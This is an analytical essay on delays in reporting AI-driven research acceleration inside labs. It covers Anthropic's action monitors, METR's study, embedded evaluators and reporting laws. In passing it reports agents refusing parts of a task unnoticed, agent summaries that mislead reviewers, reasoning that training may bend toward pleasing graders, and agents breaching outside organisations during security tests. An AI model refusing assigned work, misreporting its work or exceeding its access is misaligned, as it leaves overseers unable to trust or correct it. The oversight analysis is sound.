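In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. Staff could not read all of this work, so two automated systems do most of the reviewing. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. The other system reviews transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

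Business Today adds that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. Anthropic's agents must therefore produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and this system brings perhaps one in every one to two million to a person's attention.

That is a reasonable way to look for an agent that steals a password or sabotages a test, but the filter is designed to detect misbehaviour, and speeding up research isn't misbehaviour. If an agent found a way to train small test models at half the cost, neither system would normally flag it, so the researcher who assigned the job would have to notice.

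The researcher usually reads a summary that the agent wrote about its own work. Summaries are quicker to read than code, and human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. But a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent tries 40 changes to a training method overnight. None of them has any effect, but each test score varies by about a point by chance. On average, the best of the 40 will appear to be a little more than two points better. If the summary gives only that result, the researcher will report a gain that doesn't exist.

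The opposite mistake, missing a speedup, is just as easy to make. An agent told to fix a crash might also halve the experiment's running time, but mention this only in the last line of a long account of the crash. The researcher, who wants to know whether the crash is fixed, might stop reading after the first paragraph.

Researchers can even miss that an agent hasn't done the work. Webull, an investor news feed, describes a case from one of Anthropic's reports in which Claude agents refused parts of a task. The people in charge found out three days later, when somebody reviewed the work by hand. Missing work is about the easiest thing for a reviewer to spot, so unusually good work would probably take longer to notice.

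A researcher who doubts a model's summary can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This helps only if training hasn't taught the model to write reasoning that pleases the grader. Anthropic estimated that the chain of thought had accidentally leaked into the reward calculations in at least 2.7% of training episodes for two of its 2026 models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it aims to cut this to below 0.1%. That much leakage may not have changed what the models write, but it makes their reasoning a somewhat less reliable check on their summaries.

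A lack of alarms is also hard to interpret, because a monitor that finds nothing looks the same as one that is switched off. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's August Risk Report, describes a filter that should have caught dangerous biological requests but never ran on one of the company's data pipelines between May 2025 and April 2026. The pipeline collected feedback from contractors, and about 50,000 people had held 133 million conversations there. A setting for internal tests turned off the blocking and, unexpectedly, the filter's logs, so there was nothing for a person to review.

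Anthropic later had a Claude model scan the stored conversations. Staff read 62 that it had marked as high-risk and found none that gave an attacker useful help. The company had published its previous Risk Report in February, while the filter was still off, but had left this pipeline out of the report's scope, so an executive who read it would not have learned about the problem from it.

According to Campbell, Anthropic has proposed measuring how long it takes for agents' activity to be reviewed. This would quantify the first part of the reporting delay, but only for activity that somebody eventually reviews.

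### From researchers to managers

Labs keep their best training methods secret, partly from their own staff, because researchers who leave for a competitor take what they know with them. According to the passages Zvi quotes, Anthropic gave METR more access for its investigation than METR had expected, but the roughly 15 interviews with key staff still excluded particularly sensitive topics. An ordinary researcher probably sees less of other teams' results than METR did.

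Each team knows its own gain but little about the other teams' gains. Suppose five teams in a lab are each responsible for one of the quantities that determine the pace of progress, and agents help each team improve its quantity by 15%.

| Team | What it looks after | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Chip-hours in use each month | 100,000 | 115,000 |
| Tools | Experiments per 1,000 chip-hours | 1 | 1.15 |
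| Ideas | Share of experiments that yield an improvement | 10% | 11.5% |
| Tuning | Index points per improvement | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Scaling | Share of the gain that survives in a full-size model | 60% | 69% |
| Whole lab | Index points a month | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A 15% gain is welcome but unremarkable, so none of the five managers would ask to meet with the chief executive about it. But the gains multiply, and 1.15 to the fifth power is 2.01, so the lab is moving at twice its old pace. If someone in the chief executive's office averaged the five teams' gains, she would get 15% and could miss the doubling.

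The managers also have a good statistical excuse for waiting. If each team's figure varies by about 15% from month to month anyway, a 15% gain is only one standard error, and the usual rule of thumb requires two. But the five gains multiply to 2x, while independent chance variations partly cancel and typically multiply to only about 1.37x, which is one standard error for the combined figure. The combined gain is a little more than two standard errors, so the lab as a whole has enough evidence to raise an alarm before any of its teams does.

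Multiplying the teams' gains can overstate the total. The tuning team and the scaling team may both be measuring the benefit of the same new debugging agent, and a manager who multiplied their figures would count it twice. If all five teams were reporting the same improvement, the lab would be moving at only 1.15 times its old pace. The five reports are therefore consistent with anything from 1.15x to 2x, and only someone who can look into all five teams' methods can narrow that range. Secrecy limits how many people can do that. METR thought that the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else there about measuring the acceleration of research.

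The staff who spoke to METR did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Brinsa reports that one researcher pointed to experiments people could now try, which they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Each could have been right about the part of the lab they knew best. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

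Putting the five managers in a room together would help less than one might expect. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president, and the full set of facts favoured one of them. When every member read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the experimenters split up the facts so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate, although the four members had all the facts between them.

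People tend to talk about what everyone in the room already knows, and this follows from simple probability even if nobody is shy. If each person mentions a given fact with probability *p*, a fact that *n* people know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose five managers meet, and each independently has a 40% chance (*p*) of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all five know, such as that agents write most of the code, comes up 92% of the time. A gain that only one of them knows about comes up 40% of the time. If each manager knows of one such gain, the chance that all five gains come up at the same meeting is 0.4^5, or about 1%.

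Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, with 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had the full information. Groups that met in person did no better than groups that communicated by computer, so moving a lab's discussion to Slack wouldn't fix the problem.

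Most of these groups were probably students who had just met and had no reason to think the others had read something different. Managers at a lab know that their colleagues have other results, and they can write results down. A form with five boxes would solve the problem in the example, as long as the reader multiplies the numbers and knows which ones overlap. It would help less with impressions that nobody has put a number on yet.

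### From managers to executives

A manager who has worked out that the pace has doubled may still hesitate to tell the people who could halt her team. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that students passed on good news to another participant in an experiment more readily than bad news, even though they hadn't caused the bad news and had nothing to lose by delivering it. A manager at a lab has more at stake, but she also has a professional duty to report and would be in serious trouble if it later came out that she had kept quiet.

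This kind of reluctance is hard to study inside organizations because unsent messages leave few records. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is an exception, since investigators reconstructed the emails, logs and phone calls almost hour by hour.

#### Three requests for a photograph

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. Film from the launch showed that a large piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* traces three requests for in-orbit pictures of the wing.

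On the second day of the flight, the chair of the photo analysis group asked for images from Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to get them from the military, and Hale agreed to look into it. Four days later a manager at a contractor, prompted by worried employees, asked another senior NASA manager, Lambert Austin, what it would take to get pictures. Austin phoned the Defense Department but stressed that he was only gathering information.

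The remaining request came the same day from the engineers assigned to assess the damage, all of whom wanted pictures. Their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, wrote to his superiors in the engineering division, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Because he went through his own division instead of the flight's chain of command, shuttle managers thought the pictures were something the engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed.

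On the seventh day Hale asked the military to start planning, and it did. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers in charge of the mission, then tried to find out who wanted the pictures by asking several managers whether there was a "requirement" for them. They all said they had made no request and knew of no official one. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the engineers who were analysing the damage whether the request had come from them.

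The information got lost in small ways, though none of these people lied and most did what their jobs required. On the second day, before any analysis had begun, senior managers made it known that they weren't worried. An engineer they considered an expert assured them that the foam was no danger, but he was an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and the foam may have hit a panel of a different material on the wing's edge. The engineers used a Boeing program that had been calibrated on much smaller debris; by the board's best estimate, the foam was 400 times larger. The program predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, but the engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage. They never fully explained these assumptions to the managers.

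Secrecy also contributed, because nobody in the flight's operational chain of command had the clearance to know what military cameras could do. The managers assumed the pictures would be poor, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked. Ham also thought nothing could be done for the crew even if the pictures showed damage.

The rules called for the management team to meet every day, but it met five times during the flight. It first discussed the foam on the sixth day, after going through the shuttle's excess weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Two NASA safety officials heard about the possible request for images. One of them, the agency's highest-ranking safety official, left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

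#### How far the comparison goes

The word "requirement" caused much of the harm, and a lab could easily make the same mistake with the word "threshold". Suppose a chief executive asks five directors whether anyone has determined that the lab has crossed its threshold for automated research. All five truthfully answer no, because nobody is responsible for determining that until the next risk report. Two of them have researchers who strongly suspect the lab has crossed it, and the chief executive would have heard about both if she had asked who suspected it.

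Schedule pressure had the same effect at NASA. If foam was a real danger, the agency would have had to delay the next flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes intense pressure to deliver a part of the International Space Station by a fixed date. Ham called the earlier justification for flying despite foam loss "lousy" in an email, but by then she was focused on whether it would hold for the next launch. A lab's managers also have a next launch to think about, and believing that competitors would carry on regardless can affect them in the same way that believing nothing could be done for the crew affected NASA's managers.

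The Columbia case may also make managers look worse than they were, because the investigators knew how the flight had ended, while the managers knew of earlier flights on which foam had caused only minor damage. The board still judged the attitudes of managers and engineers to be "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic" (Columbia Accident Investigation Board). A lab will have a similar history of harmless alarms if progress speeds up a little several times before it speeds up a lot.

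NASA's engineers also had something obvious to ask for, a photograph, while a manager who suspects that research has accelerated may not know what to request. She could ask for a survey or for the index to be recalculated, but either might take weeks and settle nothing.

#### When speed is good news

Foam hitting a shuttle's wing is bad news to everyone, but a lab usually welcomes faster research. A manager who wants more chips has a reason to say that agents have made her team four times as productive, and researchers enjoy telling colleagues how much they got done. Such news travels up quickly and tends to get exaggerated on the way, so reluctance to report it can't be the whole explanation.

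Anthropic's figures fit this. The Indian Express reported that staff estimated their productivity at about 12x in the same month that METR estimated the company's pace at about 2x. The introduction to Anthropic's essay on its automated research presents the eightfold rise in code without the caveat that appears elsewhere in the essay.

Whether a manager exaggerates or understates the speedup probably depends on the question. A manager asked in a budget meeting how much agents have helped may say 4x. If she is asked in a risk review whether the pace of research has doubled, she may say there is no clear evidence that it has. Both answers can be honest, because the first is about her team's productivity and the second is about the whole lab's progress. But executives then hear an exaggerated estimate of team productivity and a cautious estimate of the lab's progress, which matters more and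 could trigger a halt.

Exaggeration also makes later warnings less useful. Suppose an executive has learned that teams usually report twice their true gain, so she halves every figure she hears. If a careful team then reports a true 2x, she halves it to 1x and concludes there was no gain. An executive who has heard 4x, 6x and 12x within eight months, while the company carried on much as before, has a fair reason to dismiss the next figure, even though it could be the important one.

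Ranges also tend to disappear as results are passed up the organization. METR's main estimate from the benchmark index was 1.9x. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the test questions give 1.1x to 2.9x, and that METR found most of them fit the data about equally well. An analyst can put all of this on one slide, but someone repeating it to the chief executive in a corridor will say "about two". The February staff survey lost information even earlier, because its answer options were coarse, which METR (2026) criticised.

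At Anthropic, the uncertainty seems to have reached the company's leaders. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who wrote in November that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, is the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He is therefore one of the two people who decide whether development goes ahead. The private version of the August Risk Report also included the possibility of a speedup of more than 2x, which the public version left out.

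### From executives to the board

Directors have some power over these decisions, but they spend most of their time elsewhere and know mainly what the executives choose to tell them.

The best-known complaint about news not reaching a lab's board comes from Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023 and is first author on the workshop report *When AI Builds AI*. In May 2024 she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that nobody had told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that its members "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She also said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

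OpenAI rejected her criticism. Bret Taylor, who had become chair of the board after Toner left, told the podcast in a statement that the company was disappointed she kept returning to these issues. He pointed to a review in which the law firm WilmerHale had concluded that the old board did not dismiss Altman in 2023 over product safety or the pace of development. Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection and the company had talked with the board about its plans for releasing models. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

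Taylor's statement is about why the old board dismissed Altman, so it doesn't settle whether the directors knew of the launch. The reply in *The Economist* is more relevant, because if the executives thought of ChatGPT as a small experiment with an old model, they had little reason to call the directors about it. The board could then have heard a lot about the company's plans for its next model and nothing about ChatGPT, and both sides would be remembering correctly.

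ChatGPT was a product, and a capability index would have shown no change on the day it came out. The case is still relevant to the pace of research, because executives pass on what they think is important, and an acceleration won't look important at first. A director who hears only about matters the executives already take seriously will learn of an acceleration after the executives have made up their minds about it.

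Waiting for a board meeting adds to the delay. Many boards hold regular meetings once a quarter, so news that arrives at a random time waits about six weeks on average, unless an executive calls a special meeting. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can order a halt first and inform the board afterwards. The delay matters if they wrongly decide to continue, because until the board meets, nobody above them knows there was a decision to make.

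### What labs learned late in 2026

The dates in three cases from 2026 show how long a lab took to find out what had happened on its own systems. These cases are evidence about how information moves through a lab, but they don't measure how fast its research was going.

In the first case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. In the second case, Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organisations during incorrectly set up tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic described its restrictions a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The third case is the biological filter that wasn't running.

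| Case | Event | Lab finds out | First restriction | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's technical report in August |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | By 31 August | 30 July |
| Anthropic's biological filter | May 2025 to April 2026 | Probably April 2026, when the gap ended | Probably April 2026 | August 2026 |

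A week after the attack ended, and four days after Hugging Face told the public about the break-in, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. During those four days, anyone at OpenAI could have read about the incident in the news without knowing that it involved their own company. OpenAI moved to contain the agents on the day it found out, so almost all of the early delay was in recognising what had happened, not in deciding what to do. The wider response took longer. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and *Featured Research*, METR's list of its publications, dates METR's independent investigation to 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

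At Anthropic, up to four months passed between the earliest test incident and the disclosure. The dates don't show how much of that time went by before anyone noticed and how much went into investigating, so four months is an upper limit on how long its leaders were unaware.

The filter had the longest gap, at about eleven months. Hugging Face could notice an intruder and report it, but nobody outside Anthropic could have seen that a filter on an internal pipeline wasn't running, and because logs were missing, people inside couldn't see it either. In that respect it is the most similar of the three to a change in the pace of research, which outsiders also can't see and which a lab will find only if somebody there looks for it.

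## Outside evaluators and reporting duties

Some labs now let outside evaluators examine their internal data, and some governments require labs to report on how they use their own models. Through both routes, news can reach directors and officials directly, bypassing the managers who might soften it.

Outside evaluators give a warning a second route to the board, which helps even if that route often fails. In the earlier example of four handovers, a warning had a 41% chance of reaching the board. If evaluators would catch and deliver the same warning 60% of the time, and the two routes fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76% (1 − 0.59 × 0.4). But evaluators rely on the lab's records and staff, so the routes can fail together. If both depend on someone at the lab noticing what the agents achieved, which happens 80% of the time, the combined chance drops to about 70%,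 and even perfect evaluators couldn't raise it above 80%.

### How METR studied Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic is the fullest test so far of whether outsiders can measure the pace of research. Anthropic started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reprinted. METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined time equaled about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the study took roughly 28 person-weeks.

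Anthropic gave METR measurements from both main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also shared its analyses of how much AI was speeding up research and its forecasts for future models, as METR's text in uncutnews describes. METR also looked at headcount and AI usage.

Brinsa reports that one of the most useful items was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Unlike release dates, these dates aren't distorted when a lab holds its models back.

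METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it checked what Anthropic's scores implied but did not produce the scores itself. If an internal benchmark had been marking wrong answers as correct, METR could easily have carried the error into its own estimate. Re-running a sample of the tests would have been a fairly easy check.

Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety research and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion, so there's no sign that Anthropic was suppressing an unwelcome result. But no outsider has confirmed Anthropic's published figure that about 6% of its computing for AI research went to safety in one week of July.

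METR took no payment, but it accepted free tokens to use Anthropic's models and spent most of them on analysing the data. During this period, one member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny discloses all this, and also that METR's willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on such access for most of its work.

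### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

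| Subject | What the public learned | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Better algorithms are among the things METR examined | The estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Bottlenecks | METR saw none that looked likely to stop progress within a year | The details behind that judgement |
| Future models | Progress could accelerate further | The forecasts |
| Intermediate measures | They helped to convince METR that the pace had roughly doubled | The measures themselves |

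In his statement, McCandlish defended the redactions. He wrote that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive, and that revealing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

That reason justifies redacting some of the evidence better than the rest. If most of Anthropic's gains came from one stage of training, a rival who knew this could immediately move its best researchers there. A single total for algorithmic progress would help a rival much less, since it would reveal that better methods exist but not what they are. OpenAI published the history of its pre-training perplexity in the same month, so at least one competitor thought it could safely release a similar measure. But nobody outside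 can tell how much of the redacted material was closer to a total than to details that could guide a rival's research.

METR agrees that the result is unsatisfactory. It says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this serious. This is worse because the hidden evidence was hard to interpret, and another competent team might have read it differently. McCandlish's agreement with METR isn't an independent check, since he helps to run Anthropic.

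The redactions matter much less to the people who can stop Anthropic's research, because its executives received the full report and its directors could ask for it. Legislators, regulators, other labs and the public lose the redacted information, so the study is a better second source of information for Anthropic's leaders than for anybody else.

METR had a narrower task in its spring 2026 review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, and it found serious problems, especially with the staff survey. Anthropic had relied heavily on evidence it left out of the public report, including its internal tests of AI research and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. It shared some of that evidence with METR, partly through other projects. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from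 automated R&D" section*, the reviewers did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

By the autumn, METR could build its own estimate from Anthropic's data and tell readers where the important gaps were. It also read the private version of the August Risk Report, which is how the public learned that the private and published versions differed.

### Evaluators with a desk in the lab

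On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea and pledged to do the same. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes the main argument for it in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks may arise long before release, while the lab is using the model internally. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's monitors and procedures as much as on its models. Both points apply to the pace of research, since a test of a finished model can't show how quickly the lab is building the next one.

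As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke anonymously to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. The labs worried that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and one idea under discussion was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work.

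On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Employees may talk to them almost as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

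Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. In the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and don't need approval. Only METR is in the top tier, which also gives it employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified.

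These terms are much stronger than the ones METR worked under from August to October, when Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. McCandlish describes that study as separate from the embedded programme. When METR next estimates the pace under the new terms, readers will learn how narrow the categories are. An estimate of algorithmic progress isn't obviously a detail of model architecture, so METR might be able to publish it, but a company that wanted to withhold it could argue that the progress came from the architecture.

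OpenAI signed first-phase agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | The public, in two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a further test of its monitoring, agreed in preliminary form | METR's first phase covers one run, within agreed access |
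| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| Transluce | Part of the same first phase on alignment and safeguards | |

These assessments don't measure the speed of research. OpenAI says the first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use, and a lab could pass every assessment while its pace of research tripled. Apollo Research will see unreleased models and talk to researchers, so an evaluator might notice an acceleration by accident, but looking for one isn't part of the team's task.

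Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, because the access is tied to particular assessments and is not like an employee's. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it cannot ask for redactions because a finding is unfavourable.

Another condition matters more for early warning: Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep a researcher's early impression of an acceleration out of the report, because impressions are hard to establish independently. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

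Financial ties also complicate outside evaluation at Anthropic. Its first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic also reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators that are new to it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. METR avoids financial ties by taking no payment, but few organisations can afford to do that, and a non-profit that relies on donations can't easily put six people into every lab.

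### Late, and dependent on the lab

METR published its study 85 days after starting it. If Anthropic worked at twice its earlier pace throughout, it made as much progress in that time as it previously would have in about five and a half months. A lab working at five times its earlier pace would have made about fourteen months' worth.

Anthropic's leaders didn't have to wait that long, because METR worked with Anthropic staff throughout and tentative results could have reached the leaders at any time. Nobody can tell from the public record how much the study influenced them. On 2 November, three days before METR published, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet its threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had. METR's work may have prompted this, or Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion on its own.

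A permanent team should be faster. If 28 person-weeks of work fell to six people who already had their laptops and knew whom to ask, the study would take less than five weeks. That assumes the six can divide the work evenly and have nothing else to do, but METR's team at Anthropic also has to cover risks, incidents and safety practices. Even so, a second estimate should take less time than the first, because METR already knows which of Anthropic's data are informative.

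The larger weakness is that evaluators can only analyse what they receive. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six days there over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They could notice the gaps because break-ins leave traces that investigators can check against each other. A gap in a chart of research progress is harder to spot. If a team had trained a promising model and nobody had put its scores into the shared table, the chart would still look complete.

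The same investigation shows a pressure on evaluators that no contract can remove. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They were probably right to worry, because a lab that regrets inviting evaluators can decline to invite them again. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made a similar point to Reuters, saying evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

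Evaluators also need somebody at the lab to act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Anthropic compares its scheme with banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR has no formal power beyond publishing a report.

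### Employees who talk to outsiders

Evaluators get much of their information from lab staff. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak" and worried the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

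Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the dispute can reduce how much evaluators learn, because a researcher who isn't sure what she may tell them will probably say less.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and forbids retaliation against "covered" lab employees who disclose certain dangers or breaches of the act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include private evaluators such as METR.

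The protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would usually exclude a pre-training researcher who notices an acceleration. Even covered employees must reasonably believe that the company's activities created a specific and substantial danger, or broke the act. A doubling in research speed would not support either belief without a good deal of further argument. California's older whistleblower law protects employees in general, but it covers reports of suspected breaches of the law, and speeding up research is not a breach.

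SB 53 creates one useful route to directors. Large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously, give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A safety researcher who suspects that the pace of research has doubled can therefore get her concern to the board without persuading several layers of colleagues first. It could take three months to arrive, but most routes inside a lab have no deadline.

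### What governments require labs to report

Governments could also demand the information directly. California's SB 53 comes closest to this. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of their own models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

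A risk assessment like Anthropic's, which discusses automated research, could bring the subject to officials this way. But the law doesn't require a lab to measure the pace of its research or report any measurement it makes. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving particular kinds of dangerous behaviour. A lab whose research had tripled in pace could truthfully report that it sees no such risk at present. A lab doesn't have to include a threshold for the pace of research in its framework, though it must follow one if it does.

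Companies also have to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model escaping control and injuring somebody, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A speedup in research, however large, doesn't count as a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of California's approach but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident. The shorter deadline helps with break-ins but not with a change in the pace of research, because there would be no incident to report.

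The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about automated research. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider it. It also calls for companies to estimate when they expect a model to pass the next level of risk they have defined, which is the sort of forecast lab leaders need. But the main report to the EU's AI Office is due when a company puts a model on the European market. If a lab uses a strong model internally for months before releasing it, or never releases it, the office might not get much of the evidence until after the model has sped up the lab's research. The code, too, is about what a model can do, and does not require companies to report the pace of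 progress.

Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. Its protections aren't limited to staff in safety jobs, but they apply only to reports of breaches.

In the United States, the federal government relies on a voluntary promise. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed on 29 September 2026, encourages companies to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord lists this as one of four measures and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Those agreements don't cover the pace of research, so a company can apparently keep the promise without letting outsiders measure that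 pace.

Some researchers want labs to track automated research routinely. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and third parties start collecting their fourteen metrics and that governments support the effort. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR on three subjects: incidents and training that might hide misbehaviour, whether a lab's agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much automation is speeding up AI research. OpenAI's first phase does not cover the third subject.

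A legal duty to report a speed-up would be harder to write than a duty to report break-ins. If a law required only a figure for "the speed-up", each lab could choose the benchmark assumptions that gave the answer it liked. A law could instead require the underlying data, such as the index score of every model the lab has trained, the date it finished training and the computing power it used. Officials or evaluators could then apply one method to every lab.

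Labs would object that such a table would help competitors. Anthropic redacted METR's report for that reason. It is a good reason not to publish the table, but a much weaker reason not to file it confidentially, and California already exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law. An agency that received the data would need staff who could interpret it and keep it secure, and an emergency services office is unlikely to have people who can tell a lucky training run from a change in the pace of research.

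## Adding up the delays

A lab keeps improving its models while a warning is being passed to its leaders, whether through managers, evaluators or a state agency. How much progress it makes in that time depends on the length of the delay and the speed of its research. This can be measured in months of old-rate progress, where one month is what the lab achieved in a month before research sped up.

### What a delay lets through

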